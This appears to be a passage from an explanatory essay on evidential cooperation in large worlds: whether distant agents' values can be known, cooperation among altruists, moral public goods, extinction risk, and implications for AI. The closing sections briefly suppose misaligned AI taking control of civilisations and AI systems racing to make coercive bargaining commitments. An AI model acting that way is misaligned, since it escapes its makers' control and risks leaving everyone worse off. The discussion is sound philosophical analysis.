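At even odds, helping has to be about twice as efficient as looking after ourselves. If P is 10%, it has to be about 9 times as efficient, and if P is 1%, about 50 times. These figures stay the same if we add more agents in the same proportions. Buhler suggests that even a very small proportion of entangled agents with other values might produce large gains if there are enough entangled agents in total. This is true of the absolute gains, but the sacrifices made by entangled agents who share our values grow just as fast.

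An agent who thinks her choices are unlikely to correlate with those of agents with other values can still have reason to help them, if she finds an action that benefits them many times more than it sets back her own goals. To recognise such an opportunity, she needs some idea of what they want.

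## What do distant agents value, and can it be known from here?

We cannot help some distant agents, even if our choices are evidence about theirs. Oesterheld gives five conditions that a value system must meet for its holders to gain from cooperation.

| Condition | Who fails it |
|---|---|
| The agent cares about the state of the world, not only about her own acts or state of mind | Someone who wants only to keep her own moral record clean |
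| She cares about places where other cooperators live | Someone who cares only about Earth |
| Other cooperators can work out what she wants | A species whose values are so intricate that outsiders always get them badly wrong |
| Other cooperators have the power to promote it | The Namuhs, who care only about their own species, which couldn't exist under our laws of physics |
| Everyone is better off if all cooperate | A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, in separate universes with 100 tons of steel each |

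The first condition excludes fewer people than one might expect. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44.1% favoured an ethics of duty or character. But 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and only 7.6% would not. Many people who refuse to kill also want fewer murders to happen anywhere, and others can help with that.

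Oesterheld invented the Namuhs as an extreme example. They don't care even about simulated Namuhs. We could do something for them if they valued all conscious beings, or all beings with language. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems, but who have probably already found any that we could prove.

The queen and king have nothing to trade, because each ton of steel that the queen turns into staples is a ton less for paperclips. Cooperation could make both worse off if production gets more efficient with scale. Suppose each ruler has 100 tons of steel, and output is the square of the steel used. If each works only for their own goal, the queen gets 10,000 units of paperclips and the king gets 10,000 of staples. If both split their steel evenly, each goal gets only 2 × 50² = 5,000. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, since resources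 usually suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, as when the citizens of one society are both happy and virtuous.

### How exact must the knowledge be?

The third condition is the hardest to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are *fragile*, meaning that a small mistake about them can ruin the result of acting on them. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, our attempts to serve them may produce nothing the aliens want.

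Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates this, because a world of repetitive happiness would be dull but still much better than a world of suffering. He admits that this judgement may reflect the priority he gives to preventing suffering. A cooperator also doesn't need to benefit any particular species. If she tries to serve one value system and fails, she may still benefit agents who hold a slightly different one.

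Whether acting on a slightly wrong guess about distant agents' values still helps anyone depends on how those values are distributed. It helps someone else if values fill a compact region, but nobody if they form a few tight clusters with nothing in between. On Earth, religions and political camps form clusters, but partly by accident. The Bible might have included a command to fast during the month of Ramadan, and in a large enough universe the founders of some other religion did something similar. This is a good reason to expect few gaps between human religions, but a weaker reason to expect none between human values and those of another species.

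### Which preferences count

People sometimes want things only because they are mistaken. In Oesterheld's example, a thirsty woman asks to drink from a glass without knowing the water is poisoned. Her *stated* preference is to drink, but her *idealised* preference, the one she would have if she knew the facts, is not to. Similarly, people who approve of eating meat might change their minds if they knew more about factory farms.

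It is less clear whether to count the changes in values that moral arguments would produce. Some arguments are tricks, and none of us wants a distant cooperator to serve the values we would have after being brainwashed. The order of the arguments can also matter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even philosophers judge thought experiments differently depending on the order in which they see them. Someone whose final position depends on the order of the arguments may have no single set of idealised values.

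Oesterheld proposes idealising each agent's values in whatever way that agent would accept, because doing so is evidence that others will idealise our values in ways we would accept. He concedes that it's very hard to find out what distant agents would accept. It is also easy to bend the idealisation towards one's own values without noticing. For example, he is tempted to think that committed environmentalists would favour intervening in nature if they thought harder about the suffering of wild animals, but they might equally think that he would want nature left alone if he spent more time admiring it.

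Preferences can also depend on distance. For example, many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uneasy if their daughter smoked it regularly. Oesterheld calls preferences about one's own surroundings *near values* and preferences about remote places *far values*. Our actions happen very far from other cooperators, so only their far values matter here. These needn't be moral values. An alien's wish for distant civilisations to be fascinating also counts if it guides the alien's choices.

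Construal level theory, a psychological theory about this difference, holds that people think concretely about things close to them in space, time or social terms, and more abstractly about distant things. Oesterheld expects this to be true of many other intelligent species, because making tools for later use, farming and forming large societies all require abstract thought. But even if aliens do think about us abstractly, we still don't know what they want.

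### What humans want for distant societies

Oesterheld found almost no research on how people care about alien civilisations, so he turned to studies of how they care about the future. In 2013, Paul Bain, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as marijuana legalisation, less climate change or a larger share of atheists. Participants judged how caring, moral and competent people would be, what they would value, how severe problems like crime and poverty would be, and how developed society would be.

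Their predictions were mixed. For example, they expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent. However, only the prediction that a change would make people more caring and moral was reliably linked to supporting that change today. Predictions about crime, poverty or technology were linked to support in only a few cases or not at all. Several later studies of other policies had similar results.

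If most cooperators have far values like these, a utilitarian who joins them should care about people's kindness as well as their happiness. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration rather than a guide to action. The researchers didn't ask about overall welfare, so kindness may have been a proxy for it. Studies in social psychology also often fail to replicate, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim may disagree about what moral behaviour is.

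Applying the result to aliens requires two further assumptions. The first is that humans care about the same things in aliens as in future humans, which construal level theory gives some support. The second is that aliens care about the same things in others as humans do. This has much less support, since humans may value warmth in strangers because they descend from animals that lived in small groups, and aliens may have evolved differently.

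One could instead study the people on Earth who already accept the reasoning behind ECL. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, taking one box in Newcomb's problem correlated no more strongly than about 0.15 with any other view, which is too weak to be useful. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one in 2012 and 2013. Members of this and related communities are mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But they may not be typical of cooperators, just as the computer users of 1970 were not typical of computer users today.

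### Evolution and culture

Biological evolution is a better guide to other species, because natural selection should work on any planet with life. Nearly all agents in the universe evolved or descend from something that did. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as innocent agents who can return a favour. Selection also produces less pleasant values, such as a taste for revenge, which is useful to social animals that can remember who wronged them.

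However, this evidence is mostly about near values. Selection can explain why an animal cares about its offspring and its partners, since they affect how many descendants it has, but it is much harder to explain why it would care about a galaxy it can never reach. Such concerns may be side effects of other traits, which would make them harder to predict.

Cultural evolution, the spread and survival of ideas, may explain more about distant agents' values than biological evolution does, because agents who cooperate probably resemble the rest of their species biologically but not culturally. Oesterheld suggests ECL appeals most to agents who are curious about abstract questions or used to describing goals as utility functions, and to those whose values differ from the majority's, since they have more to gain from cooperation. He says most of these suggestions apply mainly to civilisations like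 ours.

A more ambitious argument is limited to the agents who end up shaping civilisations that spread through space. These agents are the ones left after selection among forms of life and kinds of planet, then among species, then among societies, and finally among the people who control the most powerful technology. Their civilisations must also have found ways to share resources, punish cheats and avoid destroying themselves. The values of these agents may therefore vary less than those of all possible minds.

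The earlier stages of this argument are more convincing than the later ones. Chemistry and game theory are the same everywhere, but our ideas about which societies or people win come from one planet, where the contest isn't over. Abilities are also easier to predict than goals. Two civilisations could both have trade, contracts and courts but want to fill their galaxies with very different things. The winners also need not be cooperators. If these contests favour people who seek power for themselves, the most influential agents may be less likely than average to accept ECL.

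Later events could change the mixture again. Oesterheld would give less weight to the values of civilisations that destroy themselves or never spread into space. Other civilisations may lose control to misaligned AI.

### The objection from ignorance

Many people have told Oesterheld privately that, because we have so little evidence about what distant agents value, we should concentrate on our own values. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth disagree a great deal, and whatever we value, other value systems are probably about as common as ours. Someone from a planet where everyone agreed might have reason to give other value systems little weight.

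For example, suppose that our choices are equally strong evidence about all cooperators, and that 2% of them share our values. Suppose also that we think there is a 50% chance that 6% of them hold some other value system, and a 50% chance that none do. The other system's expected share is 3%, compared with 2% for ours, so the compromise gives a unit of benefit to that system 1.5 times as much weight as a unit of benefit to ours. Being unsure how many cooperators hold the other system isn't in itself a reason to prefer our own.

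But the calculation changes if our choices are weaker evidence about agents with other values. If the relative correlation is one tenth, a unit for the other value system is worth only 0.15 units of ours. Jim Buhler's version of the objection, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, relies on this. Alice can hardly predict what the agents linked to her want unless they share her values, so he thinks she should assume by default that she serves the compromise best by doing what she would have done anyway.

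Buhler sees no easy way for the agent to learn enough to abandon that assumption. To predict the values of the agents linked to her, she would need extremely accurate simulations that track how small accidents shape a mind, and these would probably take more resources than she could gain. If she relies on rough guesses instead, he thinks she is more likely to give something up and get nothing in return. This is a stronger objection than the one Oesterheld answers, but it depends on Buhler's claim that agents whose decisions are linked usually have a common origin.

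### Widely shared values

Oesterheld suggests looking for actions that don't require much knowledge about what other agents value. Some of these let others choose whom to help. We can learn more about what cooperators want, or make it more likely that our successors will find out and act on it. Finnveden also expects future actors to be better placed than we are, because they will know more about other value systems and will decide directly what to do with the universe.

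We can act on the little we know about distant agents' values. We can be sure that aliens care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, although many may care about preserving local traditions in general. If many cooperators share a concern, such as justice or welfare, it makes sense to give it more weight than concerns specific to one group.

Suppose 100 agents have one unit of resources each. A unit spent on an agent's own traditions is worth 2 to her and nothing to the others, while a unit spent on welfare is worth 1 to each of them. Each agent gets 2 if they all spend on their own traditions and 100 if they all spend on welfare. They therefore do better by choosing benefits with a high average overlap f.

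The argument has limits. An agent may care about her own comfort above everything until she has enough of it, and some agents have no shared concerns, so the exchange makes them worse off. Agents can also share the form of a value but not its object. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues divide morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld thinks the last three are usually tribal, because people respect their own authorities and hold their own things sacred. Promoting loyalty here would do little for aliens who want loyalty to their own leaders. Even fairness is ambiguous, since some people find inequality of wealth unfair and others find redistribution unfair.

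Finnveden accepts the principle but at first saw no decision that depended on it. For example, he felt that learning how large the future could be had already made him about as unselfish as an abstract argument could, and that any reason the principle gave him to be less selfish would therefore change little. The one application he now considers plausibly important is giving somewhat more weight to suffering.

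### Could help do as much harm as good?

Many values have opponents. Some people like Marxism or Islam and others dislike them, so Oesterheld isn't sure a compromise would count promoting either as a gain. The same could be true of values no human has thought of. If an action is exactly as likely to help those values as to harm them, and by the same amount, these effects cancel out and we can decide based on the effects we know about.

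In a series of essays about altruism under deep uncertainty, DiGiovanni denies that we can assume such a balance. The essay with the main argument, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), doesn't discuss ECL by name, but it includes contact with alien civilisations and acausal trade among the things that make it hard to compare futures. DiGiovanni proposes that we use a set of probability estimates covering everything our evidence leaves open, and call one strategy better than another only if it has the higher expected value under *all* of them.

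For example, suppose a project is certain to produce 3 units for widely shared values, and will also either gain or lose 100 units for values we haven't thought of. If the odds are exactly even, the project's expected value is 3 units. If we know only that the chance of a gain is between 40% and 60%, its expected value is between −17 and 23 units, and DiGiovanni's rule doesn't determine whether to go ahead.

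Thinking of more possibilities may not narrow the range much. DiGiovanni points out that the possibilities people notice depend on what interests them, whom they talk to and what they happen to read, and that nobody has access to information from the rest of the universe. The alien values humans can imagine are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample. These arguments remain in dispute. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited essays responding to the series and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or decisive critique.

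Oesterheld's reply can still work when the unknown effects are small or roughly balanced. If the chance of a gain in the example is between 49% and 51%, the project is worth between 1 and 5 units, so it passes even DiGiovanni's test. A project that serves a widely shared value and changes little else is therefore safer than one that reshapes a whole society, even if the second looks better on average.

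Leaving decisions to better-informed successors is harder to assess. DiGiovanni separates whether an outcome would be good from whether our efforts would bring it about without doing worse damage elsewhere. Wise successors who want to cooperate seem good for a wide range of values. But resources saved for them could end up with people who have no interest in the compromise, and efforts to spread cooperative ideas could put people off those ideas.

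The far-reaching effects of pursuing our own values are also unclear, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't favour going back to them. Buhler wrote in a later note that in 2023 he was still keen on other speculative projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary best guesses. An agent who pursues only her own values does have the advantage of knowing roughly what they are. Someone who acts on ECL has to make the same uncertain predictions about the future and also guess what strangers would think of the result.

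## What should altruists on Earth do differently?

We know so little about what aliens want that most proposals for acting on ECL start with values that people on Earth already hold. Finnveden points out that these values are at least evidence of what evolved minds sometimes care about. Because the people who hold them have minds much like ours, our decisions are more likely to correlate with those of distant agents who share these values. The values are also easy to serve, because we can support the people who hold them, avoid conflicts with those people, or ask them what they want. Nearly all the expected benefit still comes from what very distant agents do, but helping people on Earth is a practical way to serve values that some of those agents share.

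### Contests over which values win

Suppose factions A and B both care about what happens throughout the universe, and they compete for influence over Earth's future. A supporter of A can work to increase A's influence or work on something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On a distant planet, a supporter of B has the same choice between helping B and helping both factions. If A's supporter works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence on Earth. But her choice is evidence that B's supporter does the same, in which case A gains a little influence on the distant planet. Both factions also benefit from the work itself.

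Suppose campaigning gains one's own faction 1 unit of value and takes 1 unit from the other, while shared work gives each faction 0.4 units. If both supporters campaign, A gains 1 on Earth and loses 1 on the other planet, so the two campaigns cancel out. If both do shared work, each faction gets 0.8. When the woman on Earth switches from campaigning to shared work, A loses 0.6 units. When her counterpart switches, A gains 1.4, because it avoids a loss of 1 and gets 0.4. She should therefore switch if doing so makes him at least 43 percentage points more likely to switch too.

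If there are a great many such planets, she also has to count the other supporters of A who will switch if she does. If the factions are equally common, switching is worthwhile when the relative correlation is above 0.43. If the correlation is 0.1, shared work has to be worth at least 82% as much to A as campaigning is. So someone who thinks the contest matters far more than any shared project should probably keep campaigning.

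Finnveden adds that losing may be less bad for A than it looks, because if B wins and its members accept ECL, they will have reason to help other universe-wide values, including A's.

Oesterheld compares contests over a society's values to a tug-of-war. Someone who cares about suffering more than most people do might try to pull her society towards her view, at the expense of concern for nature or happiness. But her doing so is evidence that people who care less than average about suffering are pulling their own societies the other way. He makes an exception for societies whose values are far from the average among cooperators. Cooperators may all gain somewhat if each pulls such a society towards that average, though they would first need some idea of what the average is.

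Real contests that fit this argument are hard to find. Finnveden accepts the reasoning but doesn't think it changes much in practice. The rivalry between the United States and China, for instance, isn't mainly a struggle between universe-wide values. His opinions about such rivalries depend mostly on who is more likely to cause a disaster, and perhaps on who would help create a fair-minded and thoughtful society. The argument matters more for people set on spreading a single doctrine, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, or on gaining power to use for impartial ends. They should become somewhat more open to other universe-wide values.

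### Creating good futures and preventing suffering

One difference in universe-wide values does affect what people work on. *Upside-focused* altruists think that, as things stand, they should try to create a lot of good in the long-run future. *Downside-focused* altruists think they should make very bad outcomes less likely, which usually means reducing suffering. Finnveden considers these two groups the best candidates for cooperation on Earth, partly because people in both have already thought about ECL in similar ways.

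His advice to them starts with much the same rule of thumb as Gloor's, which is to help others a lot when it requires little sacrifice. He also advises them to choose their work somewhat less by their values and somewhat more by *comparative advantage*, meaning what they are relatively good at.

His guess that people should give the other group's values at least 10% of the weight of their own is consistent with very different behaviour. Suppose an upside-focused economist could do 3 units of good for her own cause, or 10 for the downside-focused cause because she knows a field relevant to it. At a weight of 10%, those 10 units count as 1, so she should stay with her own cause. She should switch only if the weight is above 30%.

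If a downside-focused colleague is in the mirror-image position, she could do better by swapping jobs with them, so that each cause gets 10 units instead of 3. This is an ordinary deal that requires some trust but doesn't depend on a multiverse. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor grants that there are many other reasons to be considerate towards people with different values. He thinks ECL adds a reason to be as cooperative as possible without worrying about exploitation. But at a weight of 10%, an altruist would be much less cooperative than that.

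Gloor's version of ECL asks more of people than Finnveden's estimate does. They should work on whatever they are comparatively best at among *all* the projects that cooperators value, even if it isn't their own top priority. Nobody can compare her skills with those of agents in other galaxies, so in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* he suggests that people compare themselves with others on Earth. He sketches a procedure:

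- List the value systems found on Earth, and weight them by the number and influence of supporters who take ECL seriously.
- Adjust the weights for accidents of history, perhaps using surveys of moral intuitions.
- Ask supporters of each value system what would help it most, and check their reasoning.
- Draw lots to decide whether to study an unfamiliar value system, with better odds for more common ones.
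- Look for changes that make a project more useful or less harmful to other value systems.

He also suggests setting aside an hour each month to think about how to help a value system picked at random. These lotteries work only if people accept the results. If someone would ignore a draw she finds inconvenient, she has evidence that others ignore theirs too, perhaps when the draw picks her own values.

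Altruists may not lose much by leaving unknown alien values out of the list. Adding a value system brings in more cooperators, but it also gives each of them more values to consider, and working out how best to help three hundred value systems takes much longer than working it out for three.

Swapping jobs is riskier than working on priorities that several groups already share. A person who misjudges her comparative advantage may do little for the other cause and nothing for her own. Others may also pretend to believe in ECL to get her help. Gloor therefore thinks shared priorities may be better for people who doubt they can get the details right, even though swaps could bring larger gains.

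### Encouraging ordinary cooperation

Most people will never accept ECL, but someone who does can still encourage them to cooperate for ordinary reasons. Oesterheld imagines two groups on Earth that face a prisoner's dilemma and whose values are equally common in the universe. An outsider who cares about neither group's goals would normally have no reason to intervene. But if she accepts ECL and gives both groups' values equal weight, she acts as though she wanted their largest combined payoff.

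| Who cooperates | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only group 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only group 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each group that she persuades to cooperate adds 1 to the total, whatever the other group does. If group 1 accepts ECL and gives group 2's values the same weight as its own, it also wants the largest total, so it cooperates even if group 2 defects.

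The assumption of equal weight matters a great deal here. Group 1 gives up 1 unit by cooperating and provides 2 units to group 2, so in a single round it has reason to cooperate only if it gives group 2's values more than half the weight of its own. At 10%, it would still defect. For the outsider, however, even a small weight is enough to justify a low-effort attempt at making peace.

If the groups meet repeatedly, group 1 shouldn't cooperate unconditionally, because group 2 would then do best by always defecting. Oesterheld thinks group 1 might punish defection to some extent, but he leaves the right strategy open. In some similar games, one-sided cooperation is worse overall than mutual defection, so an outsider who persuades only one group does more harm than good.

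### Preventing extinction

If humanity dies out, aliens may settle some of the space we would have used. ECL gives us a reason to care more about what they would gain from it. We might therefore put slightly less effort into preventing extinction from causes other than AI, and slightly more into making sure that any civilisation that spreads from Earth is a good one. Our doing so would be evidence that distant aliens do the same. If some of them die out as a result, nearby civilisations that share our values may use the space they leave empty.

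Finnveden uses an old estimate of his own to limit the size of this effect. Of the space that we could reach before any aliens, he thinks that only about a third would stay out of the aliens' reach. Intelligence might also evolve again on Earth. He considers this fairly likely because intelligence seems to have increased quickly in recent evolution, compared with the time the planet has left. If there is a one-in-three chance that it doesn't happen, the expected share of space that nobody uses is

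⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, or roughly 10%.

Even if ECL took us from caring nothing about other civilisations' values to caring about them as much as our own, the value of preventing extinction would fall by a factor of about ten at most.

Finnveden expects the value of preventing extinction to fall by less than half, mainly because he doubts that ECL would lead us to give random alien values more than half the weight of our own. At half weight, our extinction would still lose half of the value even if aliens were certain to take all the space. The table gives the remaining value as a share of what preventing extinction is worth to someone who doesn't care at all about whoever would use the space instead.

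| Weight given to the others' values | Others use ⅔ of the space | Others use 8/9 of the space |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 18% | 88% | 84% |
| 45% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 56% |
| 100% | 33% | 11% |

Finnveden's guesses about evolved aliens imply a weight of 18% without ECL and 45% with it. If we apply the same weights to any new intelligence on Earth, ECL lowers the value of preventing extinction from 84% to 60%, a relative drop of just under 30%.

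Maxime Riché comes to a much stronger conclusion. In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he estimates that other civilisations would use at least 84% of the space we would otherwise have claimed, and concludes that the scale of work against extinction is at least 84% smaller for a follower of EDT than for a follower of CDT. His estimate is close to Finnveden's 8/9, but his conclusion also requires other civilisations to use the space about as well as we would. If their use of it were worth 45% as much as ours, his estimate would leave 62% of the value of preventing extinction, rather than 16%.

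*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* hypothesises that civilisations are similar in this way and that others will take most of the space. If both hypotheses are true, altruists should work less on whether humanity spreads into space and more on whether it has good values when it does.

Other civilisations could also use the space worse than we would, or even do harm with it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives this possibility as one reason to keep humanity alive. It also suggests that the universe may already contain bad things that our descendants could put right.

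Finnveden's tenfold limit applies to people who consider twice as much influence over the universe about twice as good. Someone who mainly wants to save people alive today has no reason to lower her estimate. If ECL also makes preventing AI takeover somewhat less urgent, the two effects partly cancel for people choosing between these priorities.

### Giving suffering more weight

Some people think a good future depends on getting many complicated, specifically human things right, while a future with a lot of suffering is bad whatever else it contains. If they are right, many more aliens may share their dislike of suffering than their idea of a good society. All civilisations could then gain if each put more effort into reducing suffering and less into its own complicated ideals.

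Finnveden measures our influence on each goal by the number of agents who share it, adjusted for their power, multiplied by their average correlation with us. If 10 times as many agents share our view of suffering, but their average correlation with us is half as strong, the value of reducing suffering rises by a factor of

10 × ½ = 5.

Someone who had thought a project to reduce suffering was worth a tenth as much as a project to build her ideal society would now think it was worth half as much as that project.

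The result depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose that one tenth of the agents who share our dislike of suffering also share our vision of an ideal society. If r is our correlation with the other nine tenths divided by our correlation with that one tenth, the factor is 1 + 9r. It is 5 when r is about 0.44, 1.9 when r is 0.1, and 1.09 when r is 0.01. Doubts about whether our choices are evidence about what agents with other values do therefore remove most of the effect.

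This proposal also depends on aliens meaning roughly the same thing by suffering as we do. People who think happiness is as simple as suffering have no such reason to shift their efforts, because their values may be about as common among aliens as concern for suffering. Finnveden says he has thought about this proposal less than the others.

### Moral public goods

People may want suffering to end even in places where they will never benefit themselves. Forethought uses the term *moral public goods* for things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty abroad or an end to factory farming. Often nobody cares enough about such a good to pay for it alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all paid.

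Forethought gives an example of this problem in which a million people each own a galaxy and choose whether to fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1,000 units, any galaxy of happy civilisations at 1 unit, and a galaxy of someone else's simulations at almost nothing. Each person gets 1,000 units if everyone chooses simulations and 1,000,000 if everyone chooses happy civilisations.

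But whatever the others do, any one person gains 999 units by keeping her own galaxy for simulations. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that could do the same and found none that seemed reliable. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if a single person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, each person is tempted to leave the signing to others. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to pay for what they jointly want.

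ECL would remove the temptation in another way. If a woman keeps her galaxy to simulate herself, she can expect similar agents to simulate themselves too instead of contributing, which is worth nothing to her unless they are her exact copies. Even a dictator who owned every galaxy within reach, and so had nobody on Earth to make a deal with, would have this reason to contribute.

According to Forethought, the gain depends on the number of correlated agents who share the widely held values, divided by the number who share the agent's personal values. Forethought estimates that the gain could be more than 10^30 dollars' worth of shared goods for each dollar the agent gives up. But its authors disagree about how closely an agent's values are tied to the way it makes decisions, and therefore about the size of the effect.

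That disagreement can determine what the woman should do. Suppose a million agents share the widely held value, and one of them also shares her personal values. If her choice is equally strong evidence about all of them, the ratio is a million to one, which outweighs her thousandfold preference for simulations. If her choice is 10,000 times stronger evidence about the agent who shares her personal values, the ratio falls to about 101 and she should still choose the simulations.

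The case is simpler if she cares only about simulations she makes herself. Nobody else shares that goal, so she gives up only her own galaxy. If her choice makes every other agent one percentage point more likely to contribute, about 100,000 such agents are enough to outweigh the thousandfold preference.

These examples assume that a second galaxy of simulations is worth as much to her as the first. Many people don't spend money this way. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a larger share of their income. If people always spend a fixed share on moral goods, ECL might change which ones they buy but wouldn't make them spend more.

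Cooperation can also produce outcomes that outsiders dislike. Forethought mentions coalitions that might pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Shared goals could make a group easier to threaten, which might leave downside-focused altruists with more of the risk and less of the benefit.

### Changing what people value

Oesterheld thinks cooperators should also reconsider which moral views they promote. For example, many people care more about their own country or species for no reason that an outsider would accept, so he suggests encouraging them to care more equally about others. They could still prefer one country to another for impartial reasons, such as its tolerance of minorities.

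He would also encourage people to pay more attention to results, because most charitable donations go to charities that achieve comparatively little.

*Moral pluralism*, which gives weight to several kinds of moral concern, is closer to the cooperators' compromise than any single theory. Oesterheld is mainly a utilitarian, but he thinks everyone would gain if people adopted a mixture of values, though he says he doesn't know what the mixture should contain. Some utilitarians would reply that their theory already supports much of what other people want, such as a more equal distribution of wealth. If so, there is less to gain by persuading them to become pluralists.

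Altruists might instead promote *preference utilitarianism*, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. It resembles the compromise but also counts agents who don't cooperate, perhaps including huge numbers of very simple minds. It usually gives a beggar's wishes as much weight as a billionaire's, whereas a compromise usually gives more weight to those with more power. Oesterheld doesn't consider promoting it a top priority.

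Oesterheld is more hopeful about moral reflection, because he expects more agents to want their considered values to prevail than to want the opposite. He doesn't know, for instance, what should count as suffering in an insect, so he would benefit if distant people thought carefully about it. But people may support moral debate because they expect it to prove them right. They can't all be right, so some would be less enthusiastic if they knew where the debate would end. Debate can also make opposing sides more extreme, so he wants research on whether it brings people closer to what cooperators value.

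Another option is to give more resources or knowledge to people whose goals are probably common in the universe. He doubts this will often be among the best things to do, though sharing knowledge can take little effort. Taking power from one group and giving it to another may not benefit the compromise at all.

Finally, cooperators can study ECL and tell other people about it. Oesterheld suggests that a small group should perhaps do this before trying to help distant agents directly. If a cooperator persuades two people, those two can do about twice as much as she could alone. This growth can't continue for long, because few people are willing to think about such speculative ideas. Research could also backfire if people learned from it, before committing to the compromise, that the compromise was bad for their values.

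Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that researching and promoting ECL isn't a priority, because he doubts that people can learn enough about the agents linked to them to act differently. Persuading others is certainly of little value if it wouldn't change what they do. Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to later generations, but he thinks careful work now might reduce the risk of rash, irreversible commitments.

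### People with mostly local values

People who care mostly about their families, their countries or life on Earth have little reason to change anything because of these arguments. Finnveden suggests a test: if you accepted that your choices influenced an enormous number of worlds quite different from your own, would most of the effects you cared about be in those worlds? If not, your values aren't universe-wide in the sense that his advice requires.

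Many people probably have both kinds of values. A father might spend most of his money on his children and give 5% to whatever does the most good anywhere. Finnveden's advice applies to the values behind that 5%. It could influence how he spends that money and give him a reason, based on those values, to give more, but it doesn't serve the values that concern only his children. Finnveden hasn't worked out whether someone with mixed values faces extra difficulties in cooperating with agents whose values are wholly universe-wide.

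## What does it imply for the values of AI systems?

Altruists today control very little of the universe and can only guess what distant agents want. Finnveden expects later decision-makers to control more and to know more about what those agents want. Many or all of these decision-makers may be AI systems, which is why writers on ECL keep coming back to AI. Oesterheld's 2017 paper already discussed how to get AI systems to cooperate superrationally. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, describes building cooperative AI as the main practical implication of ECL.

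An AI from Earth that cooperates with other value systems could be useful to distant agents even if nobody here knows who they are, and whether or not the AI has the values its makers intended. Nguyen and colleagues are fairly confident that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer, and so would welcome more chances to trade. We would need to know much more about an alien to promote art or justice on its behalf.

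An AI is misaligned if its values differ from its makers' values, whether or not they differ from ours. If a distant species wants something humans would find repugnant and builds an AI that wants the same thing, the AI is aligned, and promoting its values is the same as promoting the species' values. A misaligned AI adds a new set of values to the universe.

### If people stay in control

Suppose that humanity builds AI that does what people want. Nguyen and colleagues quote a passage in which Richard Ngo imagines that people have studied psychology and sociology deeply enough to know that societies spread across galaxies end up with only a few possible values. The leader of one such society cares about people being happy. She could also give them meaningful relationships without making them much less happy, but she cares too little about relationships to bother. She would gladly accept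 a deal with the leader of a society that cares only about relationships, in which each leader spends 10% of their time on the other's values.

She can see that this is a good deal because her society has done the research. People today haven't, and a reader of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* asked why they shouldn't leave the subject to future humans or future AI. Finnveden mostly recommends doing so if people stay in control, provided that they build a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation. He makes an exception for mistakes that later generations couldn't undo.

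One such mistake is a *commitment race*, in which each side rushes to commit to a demand before the other does. Suppose two AI systems have 10 units to divide. They will split them equally unless one has already committed to refusing anything less than 7.

| | The other holds back | The other commits to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| This system holds back | 5 | 3 |
| This system commits to 7 | 7 | 0 |

A system that expects the other to hold back gains 2 units by committing. If both commit, they can't make a deal and both get nothing. Finnveden says premature commitments are often gambles of this kind, which could improve a system's bargaining position but risk leaving everyone with less.

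He thinks ECL could discourage the gamble because the gamble is uncooperative. If there is a 20% chance that the other system commits when this one holds back, holding back yields 4.6 units on average. Committing yields 5.6 if it is no evidence about the other system's choice, but only 4.2 if it is evidence that raises the chance from 20% to 40%. Holding back is better if the evidence raises that chance by more than about 14 percentage points. This is a possible reason to spread knowledge of ECL.

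*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that commitment races don't seem to make much sense for ECL alone. This is probably because a commitment puts pressure only on someone who finds out about it, and in ECL nobody does. Commitment races become a danger between AI systems that can meet, or that can predict one another well enough for acausal trade.

The other irreversible mistake is to learn too much too early, since an agent's choice is no longer evidence about anything it already knows. Finnveden says no formalised decision theory is safe from this. The problem could be worse for AI, because a system that can work out in detail how other civilisations behave might do so before anyone has asked whether it should first commit to a compromise. He suggests it might be good to stop early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

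Keeping AI systems from learning about ECL would be hard, since much of the writing on it is on public websites and language models learn from such text. It would also stop the systems from helping with the careful thought that might reduce the risk. But Finnveden acknowledges that careless thinking could make things worse, because the mistakes he fears come from learning things and making commitments in the wrong order.

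### Which decision theory should the AI follow?

People who control an AI might try to give it a decision theory that supports ECL. In the comments under *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could make future AIs more likely to practise ECL. Part of the reply was that we may be more confident about what an AI should do in a particular decision problem than about any complete theory. The person replying had no idea which complete theory was right, other than "probably not CDT".

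Developers could, for example, train an AI to cooperate with an exact copy of itself and leave harder cases open. This would avoid committing a powerful system to a theory that philosophers still dispute. But an AI that behaves well in a few test cases might not do so with agents that resemble it less closely.

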